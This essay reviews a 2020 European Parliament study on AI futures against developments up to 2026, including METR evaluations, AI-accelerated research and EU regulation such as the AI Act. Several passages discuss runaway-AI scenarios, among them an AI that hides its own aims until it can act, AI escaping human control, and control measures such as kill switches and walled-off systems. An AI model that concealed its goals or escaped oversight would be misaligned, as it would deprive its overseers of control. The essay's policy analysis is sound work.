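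Boucher was partly right about generalisation. AI can now do a very wide range of tasks, but it is much better at those where someone can check the answer than at those that need judgement.

Boucher was wrong about creativity, at least in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports an AI-generated proof that the work of multiplying two large n-by-n matrices grows as about n^2.25. Many researchers had expected n², so a program that only recombined expert opinions would not have arrived at this answer.

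Predicting words turned out to support far more than Boucher thought it could, which weakens the argument from mechanism but doesn't settle whether the programs understand anything. His central claim is hard to refute because he never specifies what would count as a paradigm shift. Someone could count reward-based training of language models as one, although transformers and reinforcement learning both existed when he wrote. AGI has arguably arrived by his own loose definition, though the results from Epoch AI suggest that it hasn't by the standard in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

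### Winter and runaway

An "AI winter" is a period when interest and investment in AI fall sharply, as happened in the 1970s and 1990s. Boucher lists disappointed hopes, unemployment, limits on computing power and restrictions on data as possible causes of another. No new winter had come by December 2026. In November, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised about $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Investment is a poor guide, because it also peaks just before a crash. METR's trend is better evidence that the technology itself had not stalled.

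Boucher describes two versions of runaway AI in section 3.2.3. In the first, an AI develops its own aims and hides them until it can act. In the second, an AI pursues the aim people gave it much too far. Told to make paperclips, for example, it enslaves humanity in paperclip factories or turns all matter on Earth into stationery. Boucher says flatly that the AI of 2020 posed no such risk. He adds that hardly anyone imagines a runaway AI that turns out well.

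The closest evidence in 2026 concerns an early step, AI speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. He concludes that full self-improvement might be less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

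Google DeepMind has given two very different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its progress and said that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements may use different measures.

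Faster research under human direction isn't a singularity, which would also require AI to escape human control. But someone writing a briefing in 2026 could not dismiss the risk in one sentence, as Boucher did.

### Work, autonomy and consciousness

Boucher describes two dramatic futures for work, one with an underclass that has no bargaining power and the other a "Digital Athens" where robots do the work that slaves once did. In a mixture of the two, a few countries grow rich and look after their citizens while others fall behind.

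Call centres are a reasonable early test, since chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, estimated that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These findings fit Boucher's milder expectation that AI would affect different workers differently, rather than the Athens scenario or mass unemployment, but that expectation is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

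Boucher thinks that people could lose autonomy even when they judge an AI correctly. Automation bias means trusting a tool more than it deserves, but if an AI really does make better decisions, people may come to rely on it for all of them. He suggests that this might be a zero-sum game, which seems too strong, because a person who lets a machine choose the route still chooses the destination. The worry is more serious when machines begin to choose the destinations too, and AI research may be an early case. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

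Boucher regards AI with consciousness, emotions and free will as perhaps the most distant future. He writes that existing AI "clearly lacks all three", then notes that after millennia of debate nobody has settled how to tell whether others have them. The second statement makes it harder to be sure of the first. Talking to a model doesn't settle the question, because a model trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any. By 2025 experts were making forecasts about the subject. David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of consciousness, was among the respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Their willingness to forecast is hard to reconcile with Boucher's "clearly", though it isn't evidence that any machine is conscious.

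### Foresight without probabilities

Boucher gives two reasons for studying extreme scenarios. Even a very small chance of catastrophe deserves some preparation, and exaggerated futures help people think about what they want from the technology. He also discusses these scenarios separately from present harms, so that neither distracts from the other. Both decisions were sound, and the separation matters because debating extreme scenarios does not help people harmed now, such as a defendant given a wrong risk score.

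The argument from small chances depends on roughly how small they are. In chapter 3, Boucher asks for arguments specific to "timeframes and probabilities", but he gives no probabilities and very few dates. He says AGI will remain speculative "for many years to come" and quantum computers are at least a decade away. He calls everything else just "speculative", from learning with a few examples, which OpenAI had already demonstrated, to brain emulation, which is still remote. A politician with limited time can't tell from this which to prepare for first.

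The best defence of giving no numbers is that specialists who did so have struggled to forecast accurately. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March a new model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours had convinced her this was much too low. Yet METR's November figure of 27 hours, on different tasks, is close to her original forecast. Survey forecasts have also shifted. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine-learning researchers in 2016 gave even odds of an AI writing a bestselling novel by 2059, and in 2019 they said 2034.

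Experts still disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. Digg (2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, reports that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. These are different milestones, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. A percentage from a parliamentary official in 2020 would have been close to a guess, and people would have kept quoting it without its caveats.

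That is a good reason to leave out percentages, but Boucher could still have roughly ranked the futures by likelihood, using material in his own text. Learning from a few examples was a modest extension of existing tools that the US military's research agency was already working on, while brain emulation needed an understanding of the brain that nobody had. He could also have named a sign to watch for with each future, such as a program that picks up a new task from a handful of examples. Members of the Parliament would then have had reason to notice GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, before the Commission proposed its AI law.

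## The policy options, and what the EU has done since

Chapter 4 of the study lists 114 policy options: 45 on regulation and economics, 28 on technology, and 41 on society and ethics.

The options vary enormously in scope. One is to complete the EU's single market for digital goods and services, and another is for programmers to write comments in their code. Moratoriums appear under both resilience and ethics, so there are slightly fewer than 114 separate ideas. Some options conflict, such as attracting more investment to AI and deliberately slowing its development. Boucher doesn't estimate what any of the options would cost.

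The chapter is more useful for Boucher's objections to many of the options. For example, he warns that deleting gender labels from training data may only hide a bias, because the program can still find proxies for gender. EU law now reflects a similar view. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus, lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, if no other data would work and they delete it afterwards.

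### Choices that come first

Section 4.1 raises three broad questions before it gets to the options:

- Should there be laws specifically for AI, or should general laws cover it along with everything else?
- Should new institutions handle it, or existing ones?
- Should the rules come from member states, the EU, global bodies or the industry itself?

Boucher says only that each approach has advantages and disadvantages. He is firmer on the common claim that regulation would hamper innovation, arguing that leaving a technology alone should be as deliberate a decision as regulating it.

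The EU has mostly combined the options. The AI Act applies only to AI, but the laws on data protection and product liability apply whether or not a product uses it. The EU created an AI Office but put it inside the European Commission, and member states can give enforcement to regulators they already had. The Commission also encourages some self-regulation through the "AI Pact", a voluntary scheme that invites companies to meet the Act's main obligations.

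### The AI Act

The Act's central idea, stricter rules for riskier uses, appears in the study as the second bullet of section 4.2.4, in the technology group, with no more prominence than the advice about commenting code. Boucher suggests impact assessments and strict liability for high-risk uses, and temporary or permanent moratoriums where the risk is unacceptable.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a few months later than Boucher had expected. European Sources Online records that the Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, reached an informal agreement in December 2023 and formally endorsed it the following spring. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with staggered dates for its rules, as set out in KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). A briefing by the European Parliament (2024) describes four tiers of risk. With the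 dates as they stand after the Digital Omnibus, they are:

| Risk | What the Act does | Main date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the practice | 2 February 2025 |
| High | Allows it, with requirements to meet first | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Limited | Requires openness about the use of AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Adds no further duties | None |

The earlier of the two high-risk dates covers stand-alone systems, and the National Law Review lists employment, education, credit and law enforcement among their uses. This date was delayed 16 months from August 2026. The later date, which covers AI in products such as medical devices, was delayed 12 months from August 2027. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of high-risk rules would have applied.

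The European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. These are fair reasons for not enforcing the rules yet, although European institutions and governments were responsible for much of the lateness. They also support Boucher's warning in section 4.3.2 that people easily agree on principles such as human dignity, but that the consensus may collapse when they have to turn those principles into specific requirements. In this case the legislators did agree on requirements, but nobody had finished working out what they meant in practice.

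The delay has a lasting effect because systems already on the market before the high-risk requirements apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027, for example, can keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also weakened a rule on skills, one of the few to come out of the societal group of options. The Act originally required companies to ensure their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level.

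### Faces in a crowd

Section 4.2.3 gives an example of how accuracy figures mislead. Boucher imagines a tool that screens faces in busy public places to find suspects. Even at 99.99% accuracy, he writes, it would produce dozens of false positives a day.

He doesn't give the size of the crowd. If 300,000 people pass the cameras, an error rate of 0.01% means 30 false alarms. If 10 of these people really are suspects and the tool finds them all, the police receive 40 alarms, and three in four point to an innocent person. A broken camera that never raised an alarm would miss all 10 suspects but still classify 299,990 of the 300,000 people correctly, so its accuracy would be 99.997%, compared with 99.99% for the working tool.

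Thirty false alarms may be tolerable if an officer compares the photographs before stopping anyone, but they are much less so if officers stop people first or if the city has many such systems.

The Act restricts this use without banning it entirely. The European Union's *Article 5* (2024), which contains the bans, prohibits police from identifying people in public by their faces in real time unless this is strictly necessary for a listed purpose. One such purpose is finding suspects in serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*). Police could therefore still legally use Boucher's tool to find some suspects. In its June 2023 negotiating position, the Parliament called for a complete ban on real-time identification, but it accepted the exceptions to get an agreement. The Act classes searching recorded footage afterwards as high-risk,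 so police can do it subject to conditions.

Nobody seems to have enforced the bans in their first year. They took effect in February 2025, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* confirms, and became enforceable that August. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action, and described responsibility for enforcement as highly scattered. This could mean that companies were obeying the law or, equally, that few people were checking.

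### Knowing that it is a machine

Boucher proposes a "right to know" under which consumers would learn when they are dealing with AI, and when a service advertised as AI actually relies on hidden human workers.

The EU has adopted the first half. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations for AI providers and deployers*. There is no matching duty to reveal hidden human workers. The AI Act will also require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, but that rule has been delayed to December 2027. Until then, job applicants have a clearer right to know that they are chatting with a bot than that a program is scoring their application, unless the decision is fully automated, in which case data protection law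 already applies.

The study lists watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI output, among its speculative technical fixes. They did not stay speculative for long. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. It then nudges the model towards green tokens, which a reader can't notice. A detector with the key counts them and calculates

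z = (G − T/2)/√(T/4)

where T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. In ordinary human text about half the tokens are green, so z is usually close to 0. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 4.2, and chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 50,000 texts. With 13 green tokens out of 20 the proportion is the same, but z is only about 1.3, and roughly one human text in eight would score that high. The method therefore works badly on short texts. Rewording a text also weakens the signal, because it replaces many of the green tokens.

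The European Commission says marks must be "effective, reliable, robust and interoperable", and the law covers pictures, sound and video as well as text. Companies with systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The marks will help identify output from companies that follow the rules, but a person who wants to deceive can use a model that doesn't add them.

### Who pays for the damage

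When AI causes harm, the victim may find it hard to show who was at fault. Boucher takes most of his options here from an expert group that reported to the Commission in 2019. The group mainly proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, who would pay for the damage even if they did nothing wrong. Insurance would be mandatory, as it is for cars. The group rejected making AI systems themselves liable, since somebody would still have to provide the money to pay victims.

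The Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance in October 2020. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a weaker measure, the AI Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

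The new Product Liability Directive became law and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI, as a product. It also adopts two of Boucher's smaller options. Manufacturers are liable for defects caused after the sale by changes under their control, and people can claim compensation for the destruction of their private data.

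What a claimant must prove can depend on whether the claim is against the manufacturer or the operator. If a hospital uses a diagnostic program that misses a tumour, the patient can claim from the company that made it by showing that the program was defective and caused harm, without proving that anyone was careless. A claim against the hospital depends on national law and will often require proof of fault. The directive doesn't make insurance compulsory. It also covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury and harm to property, so it doesn't help someone who is refused a loan by a biased program.

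### Platforms and the people who work through them

Boucher wanted clearer rules on when someone who works through an online platform counts as an employee, and on whether the self-employed may bargain together without breaking competition law. In 2022 the Commission issued guidelines that allow collective agreements for many self-employed people who work alone. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 deals with employment status, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts indicate that a platform controls a person's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also explain their automated systems to workers, and a human must make any decision to close a worker's account. These requirements go further than Boucher's option, which mostly concerned unions and legal status.

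Boucher imagined social media users being able to change platforms without losing their contacts. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 achieves this only in part. It requires the largest platforms to let users take their data elsewhere, and the largest messaging services to make their services work with those of smaller rivals that ask. It does not require social networks to work with rivals in this way.

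The EU did more with his idea of public archives. The Digital Services Act, also from 2022, requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable record of the advertisements they show, including whom each one targeted. It also requires them to give approved researchers access to data, which Boucher had suggested after noting that some researchers resorted to copying pages from ordinary user accounts. But no equivalent archive exists for personal price offers, so shoppers still can't compare their discount with other people's.

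### An office in Brussels and a panel at the UN

In 2020 the Commission saw no need for a new AI agency. Boucher predicted that an agency would look more attractive if the EU adopted measures such as audits and public records, because somebody would have to run them. This is roughly what happened, except that the Commission took on the job itself, setting up the AI Office in 2024. The Digital Omnibus has since expanded the office's role, and it now supervises most AI systems whose maker also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest platforms and search engines.

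The office can enter business premises, question staff and order companies to give access to their systems. If a company refuses, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. These powers are much the same as those for the mandatory audits in section 4.1.5. The European Union also requires the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent technical staff, but leaves the amount to the budget.

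Boucher also mentions a proposal for an "IPCC for AI", named after the UN-backed panel that assesses climate science. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. Such a panel can give governments a shared set of facts, but it has no power over companies.

### Slowing down and switching off

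Four of Boucher's options deal with the possibility of AI escaping control, among other risks.

**Controlling the pace.** Governments could limit research to small advances and leave time for experts and the public to judge each one. Boucher cites Bostrom's argument that a gradual rise in capability might be easier to manage than a sudden one. The EU has not adopted such a limit. The AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its preamble mentions models that copy themselves. But it does not limit how fast companies that meet these duties can develop their models.

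Boucher gives three objections to moratoriums. Developers may go underground or move to a country that doesn't enforce the ban, international bans need a level of trust that is hard to get, and a ban may come too late if many people already have the technology, as with deepfakes. An EU ban in effect since 2 December 2026 now tests the last objection. It covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. A company breaks the rule if it sells a tool meant to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards, though the ban doesn't cover the underlying ability. This should work against companies that do business openly in Europe, but it will be much harder to enforce against someone running a free model at home.

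The AI Act does not change the rules for military AI, because it exempts systems used only for defence. Autonomous weapons remain a matter for the UN talks that Boucher mentions.

A **kill switch** would let a person stop the program at once with a "big red button", as with industrial robots. Boucher objects that people press such buttons when serious trouble is already visible, which may be too late. The Act requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed this requirement, among others.

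**Walled-off AI.** Developers could cut an AI off from the internet or limit it to answering questions. No EU law requires this, and companies now sell models as agents that browse the web and run code instead. These restrictions would also remove much of what customers pay for, a drawback Boucher doesn't discuss.

### Did anyone use it?

Much of this legislation resembles Boucher's list, but that is weak evidence that he influenced it. A list of 114 options will match much of whatever legislators do next. He also took many of the ideas from existing documents. The risk-based approach was in the Commission's white paper, the liability options came from its expert group, and the Parliament had called for human review of automated decisions in February 2020.

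Members could certainly have found the study, because the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Repository* (2021) lists it among the Parliament's publications on AI. One link in the list points to a folder called "STOA-AIDA-tmp", so staff may have prepared the list with the special committee on AI, known as AIDA, in mind. This doesn't show that the committee's members read the study. They had plenty of other reading, as STOA published three studies on AI in June 2020 alone.

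It is easier to see how two other items in the repository could have influenced the Parliament. In September 2020 the research service published assessments of a liability regime and of an ethical framework for AI, and the Parliament voted on resolutions on both subjects the next month. Boucher's study was not tied to a particular vote. Better evidence of its influence would be a committee report that cites it for a specific proposal, or a member who remembers changing an amendment because of it.
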